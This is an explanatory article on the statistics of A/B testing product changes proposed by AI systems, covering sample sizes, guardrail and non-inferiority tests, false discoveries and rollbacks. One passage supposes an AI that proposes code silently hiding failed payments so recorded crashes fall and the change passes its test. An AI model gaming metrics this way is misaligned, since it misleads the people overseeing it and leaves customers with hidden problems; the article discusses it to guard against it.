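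In both cases the system alerted developers, who dealt with the problem. The same statistics could end a test automatically. The method also has a rule for ending a test when nothing is wrong. Developers choose a tolerance in advance, and the test ends once the data show with high confidence that any difference is smaller than the tolerance. This is much better evidence of safety than failing to find a significant decline, which may only mean the test had too few users.

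How quickly a canary test detects a problem depends on how much data arrives. Netflix records so many video starts that seconds can be enough, but a rarely used device takes longer. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) reports, using data from a streaming company, that statistical adjustment can shorten canary tests further. Netflix's two cases are successes chosen by the people who built the system, and both involve technical faults. Even with more playback data, these tests would not reveal that a change had led people to watch until three in the morning and regret it.

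### Stopping quickly for harm and waiting for gains

It makes sense to require less evidence for stopping a test than for launching a change. A mistaken launch gives every user a harmful change, perhaps for months, whereas a company that stops a harmless change by mistake can test it again and loses only a few days of a possible improvement. The company with the start screen might stop the test when the always-valid p-value for extra complaints falls below 0.10, but launch only if the p-value for purchases is below 0.01 after a full week.

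Waiting also makes the result more representative. The first day's data come from people who use the app on that day of the week, and some of them may tap on the new screen only because it is new. Serious harm is still a reason to stop the test early, even if that day was not typical.

But Lindon and his co-authors warn that too many false alarms make developers lose trust in the tests and waste time looking for faults that don't exist. If an AI system proposes 100 changes a week, even a modest false-alarm rate could stop several harmless ones, so checks for harm also need a method that accounts for repeated looks at the data.

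*Always-On Experimentation* (Sandoval, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) extends the betting approach to experiments in which AI keeps producing new changes. The experiment runs continuously, and a company can add a change when it is ready and remove it if it does badly. Each change has its own running bet, and all the changes share a control group. The company can add or remove changes for almost any reason, as long as the decision depends only on data it has already seen. The method also limits the expected share of false discoveries among the changes declared effective. The evidence so far consists of mathematical proofs, simulations and an experiment on partly synthetic data.

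### When trial and error is cheap enough

All of this assumes that a company can tolerate some mistakes and correct them. Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, call a situation *low-stakes* if a small number of bad decisions can't do serious damage before someone can correct them. They use the idea to analyse AI systems that keep learning from new data, but a similar argument supports testing AI proposals on users.

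Its first premise is that damage builds up slowly. If each decision can do at most ρ of damage, and k decisions are made before anyone can step in, the total is at most ρ × k. Suppose the start screen can place at most one unwanted order per user per day. A one-day test on 10,000 users then produces at most 10,000 unwanted orders. That would be embarrassing and expensive, but the company could refund them. If the change could delete people's photo libraries, the same test could destroy 10,000 libraries.

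The argument also depends on someone noticing the damage and being able to reverse it. If damage is slow, visible and reversible, the company doesn't have to know in advance which proposals are bad. It can try them, drop the ones that do harm and keep the rest, and the harm from its mistakes will be small compared with what it gains over time. It still has to measure the right things, because a product can get much worse through many small changes that each improve a badly chosen metric.

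Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, argues that trial and error fails when people don't see the problem. In one example, a software executive pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop the software from reporting errors, so the dashboard improves while customers have the same problems as before. This can happen without anyone intending it. If the company rewards whatever lowers the count, practices that hide errors will spread along with those that fix them.

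An AI that proposes product changes is in a similar position to those developers. Suppose it learns from past tests that fewer crashes count as success. It might propose code that responds to a failed payment by silently returning the user to the start screen. Recorded crashes fall, the change passes its A/B test, and this success becomes part of the record that guides later proposals. The company could roll the change back, but nobody sees a reason to. The company can make this less likely by preventing the AI from changing the code that records errors and by collecting complaints through a separate channel.

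Wentworth also describes problems that people miss because they don't know what to look for. In his example, someone asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator for home use and never thinks to ask whether it could be turned into a bomb. The generator works as promised, so testing it doesn't prompt anyone to ask. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, but its harm became clear only after decades of large-scale use, so no A/B test of a reasonable length would have found it.

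His main concern is advanced AI that could kill everyone, where a single unnoticed failure might leave no chance to try again. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, a reply from 2025, disputes his conclusion even for that case. It accepts that careful trial and error would probably fail to produce a powerful AI that reliably accepts correction, but denies that failure is certain and puts the chance of success at roughly 11%. In the discussion below the post, a critic of this view concedes that trial and error can work in markets where enough customers can recognise problems. Whether customers can recognise a problem is also a useful test for product changes. People notice an order they didn't place, but they are much less likely to notice that a shopping app has stopped showing them the cheapest seller.

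### What a rollback leaves behind

Even when someone notices the harm, returning to the old version mainly prevents more of it.

| Harm during the test | What the rollback stops | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The new version shows users' addresses to strangers | Further leaks | Copies that strangers have saved |
| It charges too much | Further overcharging | Money to refund, and costs such as overdraft fees |
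| Its advice leads a user to cancel an insurance policy | The same advice to other users | A user without insurance |
| The company trains a recommendation model on users' behaviour during the test | New data from the changed version | A model that has already learned from the old data |

If the new version promoted clickbait, the recommendation model may have learned that people like clickbait, in which case it will keep recommending it after the rollback. If the company uses one model for everyone, this affects the control group as well. To correct the model, the company has to know which version produced each piece of data, remove the data from the treatment group and retrain the model. The company needs similar records to work out who should get a refund.

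A rollback can also fail for technical reasons. For instance, the new version may save shopping baskets in a format that the old version can't read. It is worth trying the rollback on test accounts before any real user gets the change.

When harm can't be reversed, the main protection is to expose fewer people to the change. If even one case would be unacceptable, as with software that calculates drug doses, a 1% release is still too large, and the company has to find any faults by reviewing the code and running it without patients.

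### Testing people without asking them

Users usually don't know they are in an A/B test, so they have no chance to refuse these risks. The best-known controversy about this followed an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users. For one week in 2012, Facebook left some emotionally positive posts out of some users' news feeds and some negative posts out of others'. Those who saw fewer positive posts wrote slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones. When Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published the results in 2014, many people were angry that Facebook had tried to influence users' emotions without asking them. The researchers had treated acceptance of Facebook's data policy as consent.

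Michelle Meyer, a bioethicist and legal scholar, defended experiments of this kind by comparing them with what companies do anyway. Facebook was already deciding which posts people saw without knowing how those decisions affected their mood. A company that launches a change without a test exposes everyone to it and may never learn that it does harm. It seems odd to object more strongly when the company exposes only some users and measures the result.

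This is a good argument for testing changes that the company would otherwise have launched untested. It is weaker for AI proposals, many of which exist only because they are so easy to produce and test. Testing 100 proposals on 1% of users each creates as many exposures as launching one change to everyone, and testing them on 10% each creates as many as ten full launches. If few of the proposals are worth launching, as at Kuaishou, most of these exposures are to changes that users might never have encountered without the testing programme.

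Meyer's comparison also gives no reason for a company not to tell people about its tests. The company could announce that it runs tests, let users opt out, and ask for permission before a test that is likely to affect someone's mood, health or finances. The people who agree may differ from those who refuse, which would make the results less representative. A general notice and an opt-out would probably be enough for a new start screen, but the case for asking first is much stronger when an experiment is designed to change people's emotions.

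## How many users a one-week test needs

The smaller the effect a company wants to detect, the more users its test needs. The app's test of the new start screen had 500,000 users in each group but only a 63% chance of detecting a 2% rise in buyers. Before a test, the company can calculate how many users would raise that chance to the usual 80%.

### The sample-size rule

Let n be the number of users in each group, σ the standard deviation of the outcome across users, and δ the true effect the company wants to detect, in the same units as the outcome. The standard error of the measured difference is σ√(2/n), as before.

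A difference counts as significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the company repeated the test many times, the measured differences would form a bell curve centred on δ. With δ at exactly 1.96 standard errors, half of the tests would miss the threshold. For 80% of them to pass it, δ has to be another 0.842 standard errors higher, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.842 standard deviations below its centre. So the test needs

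δ = (1.96 + 0.842) × σ√(2/n)

and solving for n gives

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.842)² × σ²/δ² ≈ 16σ²/δ²

The exact factor is 15.7. *All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing* (2023) calls the rounded figure, 16, a widely used rule of thumb in academia and industry.

For the app's purchases, σ² is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. If the company wants to detect a 5% relative rise in buyers, from 5.00% to 5.25% of users, then δ is 0.0025 and each group needs 16 × 0.0475 / 0.0025² = 121,600 users. To detect a 1% relative rise, from 5.00% to 5.05%, each group needs 3.04 million users, 25 times as many, because the effect is a fifth as large. The two groups together would be six times as large as the app's whole user base.

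The same rule gives the *minimum detectable effect*, the smallest true effect that a test of a given size detects with 80% power. It is 4σ/√n, which for 500,000 users per group is about 0.12 percentage points, or 2.5% of the app's buyers. The test can detect smaller effects, but it misses them more often.

The company has to choose δ itself. *Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation* (2024) suggests using results from earlier experiments or, if there are none, the smallest effect that would matter in practice. The AI's own forecast would be a poor choice. If the AI predicts a 10% rise in buyers and the company uses that as δ, the rule gives only 30,400 users per group. If the true rise is 2%, a test of that size would detect it about 8% of the time, and the company would probably discard a useful change.

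### Dividing the users

Splitting users evenly between the old and new versions gives a single test the most power. Kohavi and Longbotham (2023), in *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests*, recommend moving to an even split after a ramp-up with smaller groups has ruled out serious errors. A company can detect only larger effects if it keeps 90% of its users on the old version out of caution or divides its users among many proposals.

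| How the app divides its 1,000,000 users | Minimum detectable change in buyers |
|---|---|
| One test, half on each version | 2.5% |
| One test, 10% on the new version | 4.1% |
| Ten proposals and one shared control group, all equal in size | 5.8% |
| Ten separate tests | 7.8% |
| 100 separate tests | 25% |

YouTube's AI system runs roughly 100 experiments a week. If the app tested that many proposals on separate users, it would reliably detect only changes that raised or lowered the number of buyers by at least a quarter, and hardly any change to a start screen would have that large an effect.

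A company can avoid some of this loss by putting each user in several tests at once. That works if each test assigns users independently and the changes don't affect each other, as with a new start screen and a new way of sorting reviews. Ten rival start screens can't be tested this way, because each user can see only one. Sharing one control group among them helps, but if that group happens to buy unusually little that week, all ten proposals will look better than they are.

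A test also needs fewer users if it leaves out those whom the change can't affect. Kohavi and Longbotham give the example of a new checkout process on a site where only 10% of visitors start to check out. Suppose this is true of the app and half of those people go on to buy. To detect a 5% relative rise in the share who buy, the company needs 6,400 people per group who start to check out, or about 64,000 users per group. If it counted everyone, it would need 121,600 per group, because the other 90% add noise and no information.

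### Why tests run for whole weeks

People use most products differently on different days. Someone may browse an app for an hour on Sunday and open it on Tuesday only to track a parcel, and a start screen that helps them browse might get in the way of tracking. A test from Monday to Friday misses the weekend, and a nine-day test includes two days of the week twice. The final version of Kuaishou's shopping strategy ran for two days, so its result is weak evidence of how it would perform on the other five.

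In a paper on five puzzling outcomes of A/B tests, Kohavi et al. (2012) treat one week as the minimum for this reason. A second week usually narrows the confidence interval by much less than the 29% that doubling the number of users would, because most of the users are the same people. If someone opened the app every day last week, learning that they did so again this week adds little information.

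Li and Yu (2024), in *Setting the duration of online A/B experiments*, measured this in 500 experiments at YouTube. They let r stand for the correlation between the same user's behaviour on different days. (They write it as ρ, which has another use below.) A test that lasts T days then has an interval whose width, compared with that of a one-day test, is about

√(1/T + r × (T − 1)/T)

If r is 0, each day adds new information and the interval's width shrinks with the square root of the number of days. The interval doesn't narrow at all if r is 1, because the second term cancels the gain from the first. The first column of figures below comes from Li and Yu, and the other two are calculated from it with their formula.

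| Metric | Narrowing from day 1 to day 14 | Implied r | Narrowing from day 7 to day 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily active users | 24% | 0.55 | 3% |
| Sessions with crashes | 58% | 0.11 | 14% |
| Any metric, with new users every day | 73% | 0 | 29% |

A second week adds almost no precision to the estimate for daily active users. Even a test that never ended would have a confidence interval only about 26% narrower than on its first day, because it would still cover the same limited set of people. A second week helps more with crashes, which depend less on habit.

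The paper on puzzling outcomes found that the confidence interval for the percentage change in sessions per user stayed almost the same width over 31 days. Bing treats sessions per user as a key measure of user satisfaction. More users entered the test as it went on, but the differences between light and heavy users also grew, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The remedy is to put more users in the test each day.

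Li and Yu similarly conclude from their formula that multiplying the number of users by some factor always improves precision at least as much as multiplying the length of the test by the same factor. A company could also draw new users into the test every day, but then people would switch back and forth between the old screen and the new one, which is confusing, and nobody would use the new screen long enough to get used to it. In the example, all of the app's users are already in the test, so the company can't add more. It may still have good reason to run a second week, since some effects take time to appear, but it shouldn't expect the extra week to let it detect much smaller effects.

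### Why revenue needs more users than purchases

The rule can also be written for relative changes. If d is the relative change to be detected, such as 0.05 for 5%, then

n ≈ 16 × CV²/d²

where CV, the *coefficient of variation*, is the standard deviation divided by the mean. For the app's purchases it is 0.218/0.05, or about 4.4.

Revenue per user varies more, because buyers also differ in how much they spend. Suppose the standard deviation of spending among buyers is twice the average purchase, which can happen when a few people buy very expensive things. The coefficient of variation for revenue per user is then almost 10. The company needs 121,600 users per group to detect a 5% change in the share of buyers, but about 634,000 per group to detect a 5% change in revenue per user, and the app doesn't have that many.

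A single large order can distort such a metric. If the control group's 25,000 buyers spend $30 each on average, they bring in $750,000. One $15,000 order from a business customer adds 2% to that total, as much as the estimated effect of the new screen on the number of buyers.

Even a very large online service may also have too few observations. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Variance and significance in large-scale online services* (2016) explains that the outcomes that matter to these services often have a much higher coefficient of variation than those in social science experiments, so each observation carries little information.

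One remedy is a *trimmed mean*, which leaves out a fixed share of the most extreme values before averaging. *Improving Sensitivity in A/B Tests* (2025) proposes it for metrics so skewed that other ways of reducing noise aren't enough. But trimming hides effects on the people it leaves out. If a fault in the new screen made a few users order 100 copies of something, their orders would be among the first values removed. A company that trims its revenue metric for the launch decision should keep a separate count of very large orders.

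### Using what people did before the test

A random split might put slightly more regular buyers in the treatment group than in the control group. The company can see this in its records from before the test and correct for it.

The standard method is *CUPED*, short for Controlled-experiment Using Pre-Experiment Data. Let Yᵢ be what user i does during the test, Xᵢ what the same user did before it, and X̄ the average of Xᵢ over everyone in the test. The method replaces each outcome with

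Yᵢ − θ × (Xᵢ − X̄), where θ = cov(X, Y)/var(X)

The coefficient θ is the amount by which Y typically rises when X rises by one unit. What remains is the part of each user's behaviour that his or her history doesn't predict. Its variance is σ²(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between X and Y, so the sample-size rule becomes

n ≈ 16σ²(1 − ρ²)/δ²

If ρ is 0.7, the variance falls by 49%, and detecting a 5% change in buyers takes about 62,000 users per group instead of 121,600.

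Suppose that in the week before the app's test, 5.02% of the future treatment group bought something, compared with 4.98% of the future control group. With θ = 0.7, the method subtracts 0.7 × 0.04 = 0.028 points from the measured gain of 0.10, which leaves 0.072. The standard error also falls, from 0.044 to 0.031 points. The correction doesn't bias the result toward either version, because the new screen can't have affected what people did before they saw it.

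The gain depends on how well past behavior predicts the outcome. *Covariance Estimation and its Application in Large-Scale Online Controlled Experiments* (2021) reports that, in the paper that introduced CUPED, one week of earlier data removed more than 45% of the variance in queries per user. A correlation of 0.7 is optimistic for the app. If X records whether someone bought in the previous week, a correlation that high would mean that about 72% of one week's buyers buy again in the next, which is plausible for groceries but not for furniture. If a third buy again, ρ is about 0.3, the variance falls by only 9%, and the company still needs about 111,000 users per group.

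Past data tends to help most with the metrics that a longer test helps least, because both effects come from users' habits. Li and Yu's formula for tests with earlier data implies that, in a one-week test, one week of earlier data would remove about 80% of the variance for daily active users but only about 22% for crashes. Those figures assume that people's habits stay constant, so the real reductions are probably smaller. There is no past data for new users, or for an error that never occurred in the old version.

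Many companies estimate a single θ from all users in the test. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Ensuring Trustworthy Online A/B Testing* that this can add noise when the change affects some kinds of users more than others. In about 0.1% of experiments at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, using a single θ made the standard error more than three times as large as with no correction. The paper recommends a separate θ for each group.

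Data from the test often predict the outcome better than older data do, but they are riskier to use. If the new screen leads people to view more products and so buy more, correcting for the number of products viewed would remove part of the effect the company wants to measure. *Variance reduction combining pre-experiment and in-experiment data* (Lin, 2024) develops a way to use some of this information without that bias and reports substantial further reductions in noise at the online marketplace Etsy.

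### Reading YouTube's results backwards

The sample-size calculation can also be run in reverse, to estimate the number of users in a test from its published interval. One of the AI-designed changes at YouTube raised the site-wide metric by 0.06%, with an interval from 0.03% to 0.09%. Half the interval's width is 0.03 points, and dividing that by 1.96 gives a standard error of about 0.015%.

The number of users needed depends on the metric's coefficient of variation. If the metric's standard deviation equals its mean, the relative standard error is √(2/n), where n is the number of users per group. Setting that equal to 0.000153 gives about 85 million users per group.

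The figure of 85 million users only illustrates the scale of such a test, because Wang and colleagues don't name the metric or report how many users took part or for how long. If the standard deviation were twice the mean, the estimate would be about 340 million. If YouTube adjusted for users' past behaviour, and that behaviour had a correlation of 0.9 with the metric, the estimate would fall from 85 million to 16 million. The published interval is given to only two decimal places, and rounding alone could put the estimate anywhere between about 63 and 123 million.

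The standard error itself is more informative because it requires no assumptions about the metric. A test this precise has at least 80% power to detect effects of about 0.043% or more, so the AI system's gains of 0.05% and 0.06% are only just above what YouTube can reliably detect. If a proposal truly raised the metric by 0.02%, a test like this would show a significant gain about a quarter of the time. A change that lowered the metric by 0.02% would also usually produce no significant result.

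### Why "no significant decline" is weak evidence of safety

Companies often conclude that a change hasn't harmed a guardrail metric because the test shows no significant decline, but the test may have had too few users to detect one. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) warns computing researchers against making the same mistake by claiming that a cheaper method performs as well as an expensive one because the difference isn't significant.

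Suppose 40% of the app's users come back on another day in the same week, and the new screen lowers this to 38%. One in 20 users who would have returned no longer does. With 2,000 users per group, the standard error of the difference is about 1.5 percentage points, so the test would show no significant decline, and the screen would pass, about 75% of the time.

Alcain, Kang and colleagues (2026), who all work at Meta, point out in *Neutral Is Not Free* that this rule is most lenient when the company knows least about a change's effect. Almost any change passes if the test is small enough, but in a huge test even a trivial decline is significant and the change fails. A team that wants its change to pass therefore has a reason to collect less data. Their paper is about *neutral launches*, changes that aren't meant to improve the product for users, such as moving code to a new system or replacing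 an outdated component. They expect such launches to make up a growing share of tests as the cost of developing changes falls. AI systems that write code are likely to add to their number.

YouTube's results include changes of this kind. The first of the AI's two improvements in training speed changed the site-wide metric by −0.01%, with an interval from −0.05% to +0.03%. Wang and colleagues say the faster training came without any sacrifice in business metrics, but the data are also compatible with a loss of 0.05%, about as large as the gains they report for other changes. Another change, a refinement of the model's structure, raised the metric for the watch page but had an estimated site-wide effect of −0.02%, with an interval from −0.05% to +0.01%. Losses of this size may be acceptable in exchange for training that takes an eighth of the time. But the company can judge that only if it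 has decided how large a loss it would accept, and Wang and colleagues report no such limit for these launches.

### Testing whether a loss is small enough

A *non-inferiority test* reverses the burden of proof. The company first chooses a margin Δ, the largest decline it is willing to accept. As *Multiple testing* (2026) sets out, the test then compares two hypotheses about the true effect of the new version:

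H₀: effect ≤ −Δ (the new version is worse by the margin or more)

H₁: effect > −Δ (the new version is better, equal, or worse by less than the margin)

The company starts by assuming that the change does too much harm, and the change passes only if the data rule this out. With a 5% error rate, the company subtracts 1.645 standard errors from the measured effect and checks whether the result is still above −Δ. The multiplier is 1.645 instead of 1.96 because the test is one-sided. If the true decline is as large as the margin Δ, the change passes at most 5% of the time.

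If the change truly has no effect, the number of users per group that gives it an 80% chance of passing is

n = 2 × (1.645 + 0.842)² × σ²/Δ²

If 40% of users return, σ² is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. A relative margin of 1% allows the share to fall from 40.0% to 39.6%, so Δ is 0.004 and each group needs about 185,500 users.

| Relative margin | Lowest acceptable share of returning users | Users needed per group |
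|---|---|---|
| 5% | 38.0% | 7,400 |
| 2% | 39.2% | 46,400 |
| 1% | 39.6% | 185,500 |
| 0.5% | 39.8% | 742,000 |

With 500,000 users per group, the app can use a margin of about 0.6% but not 0.5%. These figures also assume that the change is harmless. If the change lowers the share of returning users by half the margin, which the company has said it would accept, the test needs four times as many users to show with the same power that the drop is smaller than the margin.

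With 185,500 users per group, the standard error is about 0.16 points, so the new screen passes only if the measured share of users who return falls by no more than about 0.13 points. If 40.0% of the control group and 39.9% of the treatment group return, the screen passes. If the treatment group's figure is 39.8%, it fails, although that decline isn't statistically significant. This result means only that the company hasn't yet ruled out an unacceptable loss, not that the screen is harmful, and the company may need a larger test.

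A team could pass almost any change by choosing the margin after seeing the results. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* recommends fixing the margin in advance and basing it on something substantive instead of picking a round number. For the app, a 1% margin allows a change that causes 4,000 people a week not to come back. Whoever sets the margin should be willing to defend losing that many people, and ideally shouldn't gain from the launch.

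### Passing several guardrails at once

Most companies have more than one guardrail. Suppose the app has ten independent guardrails, and each non-inferiority test has 80% power. A harmless change then has a 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, chance of passing all ten. The company would reject almost nine out of ten harmless changes, including ones that raise purchases. Real guardrails are correlated, since a person who visits more often usually also spends more time in the app, so the chance of passing all ten is probably higher than 11%. If the guardrails were perfectly correlated, it would be 80%.

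Under this rule, the danger of a small test is that it holds back harmless changes. If the company instead rejected changes only when they showed a significant decline, a small test would let harmful ones through. Holding back harmless changes is the much better mistake for someone worried about harm, but a company that makes it often enough will be tempted to drop the tests.

Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, describe how Spotify deals with this. The company recommends launching a change only if it meets four conditions:

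1. At least one target metric improves significantly.
2. Every guardrail metric passes its non-inferiority test.
3. No metric shows a significant decline.
4. No check on the quality of the test itself fails.

In one example, a change is meant to increase the minutes of music people play. Podcast minutes are the guardrail, so that music doesn't gain only at the expense of podcasts. The test also checks whether either metric, or the share of users who have a crash, gets significantly worse.

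The third condition adds to the second because a change can pass a non-inferiority test and still be significantly worse. Suppose the app tests its new screen on 500,000 users per group, and the share who return falls from 40.0% to 39.8%. This fall is significant, at about two standard errors. But the company can also be confident that the true fall is less than 0.4 points, so the screen passes at a 1% margin, even though about 1,000 fewer people in the treatment group came back. Spotify's third condition can flag such a case, although the company may still decide that the loss is worth it.

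The fourth condition includes a check that the groups are the right size. If the team meant to split a million users evenly but the app recorded 500,000 in the control group and only 495,000 in the treatment group, chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. The new screen may be crashing on some phones before the app records the visit, which would leave the worst-affected users out of the results.

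Spotify keeps the overall power at 80% by raising the power of each test. It divides β, the acceptable chance of missing a good change (here 20%), equally among the tests of the G guardrails and the target metric, so each test may miss with a probability of at most β/(G + 1). With ten guardrails, that is 0.2/11, or about 1.8%, so each test needs about 98% power. The chance that at least one test misses a good change is then at most 20%, whether or not the metrics are independent.

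For the app's returning users and a 1% margin, this raises the requirement from 185,500 to about 419,000 users per group. Allowing for false alarms from the third and fourth conditions, at a total rate of 5%, raises it to about 441,000. The app has enough users for one such test at a time, or 52 one-week tests a year. An AI system that proposed 100 changes a week would fill a year's schedule in about half a week, unless the company could run many of the tests on the same users.

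The significance level of the guardrail tests needs no such correction. A change that does too much harm to one metric has at most a 5% chance of passing that metric's test, and adding more guardrails can only make it harder to pass them all. Target metrics do need the correction because success on any one of them is enough. A company with five target metrics should use a 1% threshold for each.

### Weighing the size of a possible loss

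According to Alcain and colleagues, teams often give up on non-inferiority tests because they need so many users, and go back to checking for a significant decline. They propose calculating an *expected loss* instead. If m is the measured effect and s its standard error, it is

expected loss = s × φ(m/s) − m × Φ(−m/s)

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point, and Φ is the share of the area under the curve to the left of that point. The result is the expected loss, which equals the chance that the change does harm multiplied by the average size of the harm if it does. Meta's rule blocks a launch if the expected loss is more than 1% of the metric, and sends the launch to a reviewer if the loss is from 0.3% to 1%.

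Suppose the app's developers run a small test and a large test of a code migration, and in each test exactly the same share of users returns in both groups. The formula gives a 50% chance of some harm in both tests, but the small test's result is consistent with much larger harm than the large test's.

| Users per group | Standard error, relative to the 40% who return | Expected loss | Decision |
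|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 3.9% | 1.5% | Block |
| 185,500 | 0.4% | 0.16% | Launch |

Both migrations would have passed under the old rule. With the new rule, a team can't get a change through by running a tiny test, and a reviewer can compare the expected loss with what the company gains from the migration.

The formula treats every possible effect as equally plausible before the test. Most real migrations have small effects, so the formula probably exaggerates the danger in small tests. Alcain and colleagues suggest using the record of past launches to correct this, but the correction also makes it harder to block a harmful change. That would be especially risky if the record came from engineers' migrations and the new migrations came from an AI system that makes different mistakes.

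The evidence for the method is still thin. Alcain and colleagues compared it with an expert committee's decisions on 17 experiments, 14 of which the committee had launched and three of which it had blocked. The 1% threshold reproduced all 17 decisions, but they had chosen that threshold to fit those decisions. When they left out each experiment in turn and set the threshold from the rest, the method agreed with all 14 launches and two of the three blocks. Even perfect agreement would only show that the method matches the committee's judgement, and nobody knows how many of the 14 launches did harm. YouTube considers an improvement of 0.05% worth launching, so the 1% threshold is also high by its standards, although the two companies may be measuring very different things.

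## False results when an AI proposes hundreds of changes

If a company tests hundreds of AI proposals, some changes that do nothing will seem to raise purchases. A significance threshold of 5% limits how often a useless change passes its test, but the share of passing changes that are useless, called the *false positive risk*, also depends on how many of the proposals work.

### How many winners are false

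Suppose the company tests 100 proposals with 80% power, and 10 of them work while 90 have no effect. On average, the tests detect 8 of the 10. Each of the other 90 has a 5% chance of showing a significant difference, but half of those differences are losses, so the company can expect 90 × 0.025 = 2.25 false gains. About 22% of the 10.25 gains it expects to find are therefore false. If only 3 of the 100 proposals work, it can expect 2.4 real gains and about 2.4 false ones, which raises the false share to about half.

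In general, if π is the share of tested changes that work and α is the significance threshold,

false positive risk = (α/2)(1 − π) / [(α/2)(1 − π) + power × π]

| Tested changes that work | Real gains found per 100 tests | False gains per 100 tests | Winners that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 26.4 | 1.7 | 6% |
| 15% | 12.0 | 2.1 | 15% |
| 10% | 8.0 | 2.3 | 22% |
| 3% | 2.4 | 2.4 | 50% |
| 1% | 0.8 | 2.5 | 76% |

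These figures assume that every change that doesn't work has no effect at all. A harmful change is less likely to win by chance, but it does more damage if it wins.

Testing more proposals of the same quality leads to more mistakes, but the false positive risk stays the same because real and false gains grow in proportion. At 100 tests a week and a 10% success rate, the company would launch about 117 useless changes a year, each adding code that someone has to maintain.

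Extra proposals are often weaker. Suppose engineers test their 20 best ideas, 4 of which work. They can expect 3.2 real gains and 0.4 false ones. An AI system then adds 80 proposals, 4 of which also work. These bring another 3.2 real gains but 1.9 false ones. Overall, the share of winners that are false rises from 11% to 26%. The company still gains from the AI's proposals, but it should trust a winner from the AI less than one from the engineers.

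More tests can also mean fewer users for each. If the app splits its users among ten separate tests, each test has about a 44% chance of detecting a 5% rise in buyers. If only 10% of the changes really work, about a third of the winners would be false.

### The share that launches and the share that works

Only 2.7% of the ideas from Kuaishou's system led to a launch, but that figure is a poor guide to false positives, because most of the other ideas never reached a live test and so had no chance to win by luck. The 10% of its 100 live tests that won is more useful, but it still mixes real gains with false ones. If w is the share of tests that win, the share of tested changes that work is

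π = (w − 0.025) / (power − 0.025)

With 80% power, a win rate of 10% implies that about 9.7% of the tested changes work and that about 2.3 of every 10 winners are false. With 40% power, the same win rate implies that 20% of the changes work and that the tests miss most of them. These figures are illustrations, because Kuaishou's tests may have had a different threshold or power, and the system's required minimum gain may have removed some false winners. Under the same formula, a company would have a win rate of 2.5% if none of its ideas worked, so a rate that low may not reflect any real improvements.

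Screening before the live test can raise π. In a separate study, *AgentX* describes a system that combined parts of published recommendation models into 214 new designs. The system tried them on public data and sent only 22 to live tests, where 5 showed gains and 2 passed a launch review. If none of the 22 had worked, chance would have produced an average of about 0.5 false gains at the usual threshold, so most of the 5 gains are probably real. These results are only loosely comparable with the 100 earlier tests because the changes were of a different kind.

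### Why winning effects look too large

Even when a winning change works, its measured gain is usually too high, an error called the *winner's curse*. Suppose the new start screen truly raises the number of buyers by 2%. The company launches the screen only if the measured gain is significant, so it tends to launch when the random split happened to put more likely buyers in the group that saw the new screen, which pushes the measured gain above 2%.

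| Users per group | Chance of a significant gain | Smallest significant gain | Average gain when significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 11% | 5.4% | 6.7% |
| 200,000 | 31% | 2.7% | 3.6% |
| 500,000 | 63% | 1.7% | 2.5% |

The true gain is 2% in every row. In the smallest test, a gain has to reach 5.4% to count as significant, so any significant gain overstates the true one.

Choosing the best of several proposals has a similar effect. If the app tests ten start screens that don't affect whether people buy, and each screen's group is the same size as the one shared control group, the best screen will seem to raise the number of buyers by about 2.2% on average.

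A company that adds up the gains from its winning tests will therefore overestimate how much its product has improved. If Kuaishou's 0.561% rise in app time is such a sum, it is probably too high. The exaggerated gains can also mislead the AI, which may treat the luckiest result in its records as the most promising direction to explore.

### Stricter thresholds, repeat tests and shrinkage

With a 1% threshold, the 90 useless changes produce 0.45 false gains instead of 2.25. If the number of users stays the same, power falls from 80% to about 59%, so the company finds 5.9 of the 10 good changes instead of 8. About 7% of its winners are then false. To keep 80% power, each test would need about 49% more users.

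Repeating only the tests that won often takes less testing. The company would repeat about 10 of its 100 tests, with a new random split so that chance differences between the old groups don't carry over. On average, 6.4 of the 8 real gains would pass again, but only 0.06 of the 2.25 false ones would, so fewer than 1% of the remaining winners would be false. The repeat test also gives an estimate free of the winner's curse, if the company reports it whether or not it is significant.

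Kuaishou's system applies a similar rule to lessons from training models on past data. A lesson needs support from at least two independent runs before it can guide later work, and another AI agent tries to disprove the proposed explanation. If the explanation is still disputed, the system keeps the lesson but attaches a warning.

*Shrinkage* corrects the size of an estimate without another test. It moves the measured effect towards what similar changes usually achieve, and it moves noisy estimates further. If true effects are centred on zero and follow a bell curve, the corrected estimate is

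m × τ² / (τ² + s²)

where m is the measured effect, s its standard error and τ the standard deviation of true effects among similar changes. The app measured a gain of 0.10 percentage points with a standard error of 0.044. If τ is 0.05 points, the corrected gain is about 0.057 points, and the company should expect about 570 extra buyers a week after a full launch instead of 1,000.

The company can estimate τ from its past tests, including the ones that failed. It has to subtract the variance due to noise, or the estimate will be too large. AI proposals need a separate estimate of τ if their effects differ from those of human ideas. The formula also treats very large effects as almost impossible, so it would shrink the estimated gain from a rare success like Bing's longer ad titles too much. A repeat test can show whether such a gain is real.

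### Controlling false discoveries in a stream of tests

The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of false results among those a company declares real. A company can limit this rate without knowing how many of its proposals work. The usual methods adjust the thresholds of a fixed set of tests, but an AI system may keep adding proposals to a running experiment.

In Always-On Experimentation, each change has its own running bet, which starts at $1. Sandoval and colleagues set a separate threshold for each change when it enters the experiment:

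αₐ = α × γₐ × (D + 1)

Here α is the false discovery rate the company accepts, D is the number of discoveries so far, and γₐ is the change's share of a fixed budget. The shares of all changes must add up to at most 1. The company declares a change effective when its bet reaches 1/αₐ.

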